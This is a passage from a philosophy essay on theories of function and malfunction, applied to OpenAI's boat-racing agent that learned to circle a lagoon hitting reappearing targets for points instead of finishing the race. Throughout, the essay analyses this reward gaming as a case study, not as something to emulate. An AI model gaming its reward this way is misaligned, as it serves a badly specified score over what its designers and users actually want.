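In 2022 Harriet Fagerberg objected that Garson's wider theory produces conflicts of this kind in living things. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals pursue things that help them survive and reproduce, such as food and sex. In an addict, learning may give the same system the function of pursuing cocaine at the expense of both. Similarly, an antibody may have the evolved function of attacking foreign particles and also acquire the function of attacking a person's healthy tissue, through selection within that person's body. Fagerberg thinks this is a good reason to reject the theory, because it counts the same effect as both a function and a dysfunction.

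The first of Garson's two replies is to accept the conflicts as an interesting consequence of the theory. A theory of belief can allow a person to hold contradictory beliefs without being wrong, and he thinks a theory of function can likewise allow conflicting functions.

His second reply is that the traditional theory has conflicts too, because natural selection can act on groups as well as on individuals. A trait might be an adaptation for one thing at one level and for something contrary at another. In his example, selection among individuals may favor sexual aggression in water striders, which are pond insects, while selection among groups works against it. Millikan also allows conflicts between functions. The phrase "pass the salt" has the direct function of getting someone to pass the salt, but a sarcastic speaker can give it a contrary derived function.

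The water striders are a weaker example than Garson needs. If groups with less aggression do better, that explains why aggression is rarer than it would otherwise be, but it doesn't give aggression a different function. Millikan's example is better because in it the same words have two functions.

The first reply works well for the boat. It is consistent to say that the loop does what training kept it for but not what OpenAI wanted, and this tells an engineer more than saying only that the boat is broken. Fagerberg's worry is more serious in medicine, where people want to know whether a condition is a dysfunction and may not be satisfied to hear that the answer depends on which history you use.

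Sometimes the two functions come one after the other. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children started playing with it and its makers sold it as one and changed it to suit, for example by adding colors. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers have hardly changed it to lubricate better, so Grzankowski, Downes and Forber consider it to still be a water displacer. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers first train them to predict the next word and then train them further to give good answers.

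If OpenAI's agent began by imitating people, training on points might then have reshaped its steering for a new job, much as Play-Doh was changed from a wallpaper cleaner into a toy. The boat's later use as a warning about badly chosen rewards is more like the use of WD-40 as a lubricant. Clark and Amodei used the circling as a warning, but they report no further training to make it a better one.

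Like Shea's rat with the electric current, the cocaine example shows that a function can be harmful. Garson also mentions a conjecture that natural selection favors psychopathy as long as it is very rare. If that were true, some features of psychopathy would have functions and be just as harmful. Zebra stripes show that an effect can be a function without anyone intending it or consciously pursuing it. So the circling can have the function of hitting targets even though OpenAI was right to be unhappy with it, nobody planned it, and nothing suggests that the network knows what points are.

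### How the loop itself could go wrong

If the loop's function is to hit the targets as they reappear, the loop itself can malfunction, whether or not failing to race is also a malfunction. For example, damage to the file that holds the boat's parameters might make it turn more tightly, so that it reaches the targets before they reappear and scores only on every second lap.

A single early arrival isn't necessarily a malfunction. Garson points out that stripes don't always deter flies. Similarly, when actions are sampled from a policy, some will be poor. A boat that turns into the lagoon 99 percent of the time will drive past it about once in a hundred visits, even when nothing is wrong. On Garson's account, a trait's history determines its function, and its present dispositions determine whether it can perform that function. The boat that drives past once still has this ability, which the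 damaged boat has partly lost.

A lasting failure can also come from the environment rather than a defect. Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction defended*, quotes Carolyn Price's observation that a device may fail for either reason. If someone changes the game so that targets never return, the trained boat may well go on circling an empty lagoon. The circling would still have its function but couldn't perform it, just as healthy lungs can't perform theirs under water.

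The loop and the racer can therefore come apart in either direction:

| What happens | The loop | The boat as a racer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The boat circles and hits the targets | Works | Fails |
| Damage makes it arrive before the targets reappear | Malfunctions | Fails |
| The targets stop reappearing | Sound, but can't perform its function | Fails |
| Damage makes it miss the lagoon and finish the race | Malfunctions | Succeeds |

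If functions don't depend on anyone's wishes, malfunctions don't either. The boat in the last row can therefore count as malfunctioning, odd as that sounds, even though nobody at OpenAI would have wanted to repair it.

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies has argued that historical theories of function can't allow malfunctions. Selection favored hearts that could pump, so on his reading, only hearts with whatever enables them to pump belong to the functional type. A heart that lacks it doesn't belong to the type, so it has no function and can't fail to perform one.

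Sullivan-Bissett replies that Davies's argument applies at most to things that were defective from the start. A heart that once worked did belong to the type, and Davies gives no argument that it stops belonging when it breaks. For hearts that never worked, Sullivan-Bissett proposes a category that includes more than the successful hearts but not everything selection could have acted on.

The same difference arises with computer files. If an error damages the boat's parameters after it has been circling successfully, the first reply is enough to count this as a malfunction. If the error happens during copying, the copy never worked, and we need something like the wider category. It seems reasonable to include the faulty copy in that category, since it came from a working boat by a process that normally produces working boats.

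### After the last update

Engineers often stop training a program when it performs well enough and then run it with its parameters fixed. On Butlin's view, a system that became an agent during training remains one afterwards, even though it can no longer learn. He prefers to define agents by their actions, and actions by how they came about. A system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. If being an agent instead required the ability to learn, the system would stop being one when training ended.

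The loop should keep its function after the parameters are frozen, for a similar reason. The boat circled during training and earned points for it, and freezing the parameters doesn't change that history.

The demand for recent selection is harder to meet, because OpenAI froze the boat in 2016 and it has had no selection for ten years. Godfrey-Smith's cave fish may have eyes that are no longer for seeing, but the fish would have kept breeding, and something other than sight would have determined whether the eyes persisted. Nothing has changed or replaced the boat's parameters since 2016. A seed kept in a freezer for ten years doesn't evolve, and its parts presumably have the same functions as when it went in. It therefore makes more sense to ask what the last round of selection favored than how long ago it took place.

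More training could remove the function even if the circling continued. Suppose OpenAI stopped awarding points in the lagoon, awarded them for finishing, and trained the same network for millions more steps. The boat might still circle the lagoon occasionally, because some of the parameters that make it turn there also help it round a bend on the way to the finish. The circling would then have lasted through many updates without earning points. It would be like the cave fish's eyes, and on Godfrey-Smith's view it would eventually lose the function of hitting targets.

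Butlin says that his claims about agents concern particular implementations, meaning programs as they run on some machine, and not algorithms in the abstract. If the boat's program is copied to another computer, the copy is a new implementation that has never learned anything. Its key presses still result from learning, because they depend on numbers that training produced on the first computer. Butlin doesn't discuss copies, but his definition only requires that outputs come from a process that includes the right kind of learning, and the copy's outputs do.

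Those who think functions require copying may find the file on the second machine a better candidate, since it has a real ancestor, but they also care why it was copied. If an engineer backs up every file each night, the agent wasn't copied because of the points it scored, and the copy gets no direct function that the original lacked. Suppose instead that OpenAI had released several exploiting agents, and teachers had passed this one on more than the others because its circling was easy to understand. After enough rounds of copying, the circling in the latest copies might have a direct function of showing students how a reward can go wrong. It would then be more like Play-Doh, except that it would have gained its new function through copying instead of redesign.

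### An imitator and an accident

Suppose someone records the boat's screens and key presses, then uses supervised learning to train a second network to press the same keys. The second boat may circle exactly like the first. Butlin denies that a network trained this way is an agent. The recordings show the boat turning into the lagoon because that turn led to more points later, but the second network's training never took later points into account.

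The mimic's circling can still have a function, because Butlin accepts that supervised networks can have functions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein say that the function of a language model's weights depends on how they helped to reduce the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. For the mimic, the error is any difference between its key presses and the recorded ones. If the first boat arrived too early on one recorded lap and missed a target, the mimic fulfills its function by missing it too. Hitting the target would earn more points but increase the error. So the mimic's circling has the function of matching the first boat, and hitting targets is at best a further effect.

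A theory based on copying might more readily assign a function to the mimic's circling. The mimic circles the way it does because the first boat did, and it would have circled in the opposite direction if the first boat had. If the person making the recordings chose the first boat over several others because it scored best, its points help explain why there is a second circling boat. By Millikan's definition, the mimic's circling might even have a direct function of hitting targets, which the fully trained original's circling probably lacks on a strict reading.

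A boat with no history is the hardest case for any historical theory. Philosophers usually discuss such cases using the swampman, a version of Millikan's accidental double that forms in a swamp. Butlin accepts that a swampman would not immediately be an agent, though he admits that some may find this troubling. He considers basing agency on what happens inside a system when it acts, but this would make it hard to explain why DQN is an agent and AlexNet is not, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

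*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), however, calls it arguably a bad result that such a creature's states would have no functions and therefore no content, so its thoughts would not be about anything. *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function* says that if functions are real causes in nature, identical organisms must have identical functions, and the basic selected-effects theory needs amending.

Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock. Whether two people are siblings depends on who their parents were, not on what they can do now. This seems a good answer as far as explanation goes. If a network matched the trained boat's by accident, it would circle just as well, but points earned earlier wouldn't explain why. They probably do explain why OpenAI's boat circles.

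Such an accident is also extremely unlikely. The networks that learned to play Q\*bert had 1.7 million parameters. If a computer stores each one as 32 binary digits, the chance of producing a particular network at random is about one in 2 to the power of 54 million. Many slightly different networks would also circle, so the chance of producing any one of them is higher, but still too small to matter in practice.
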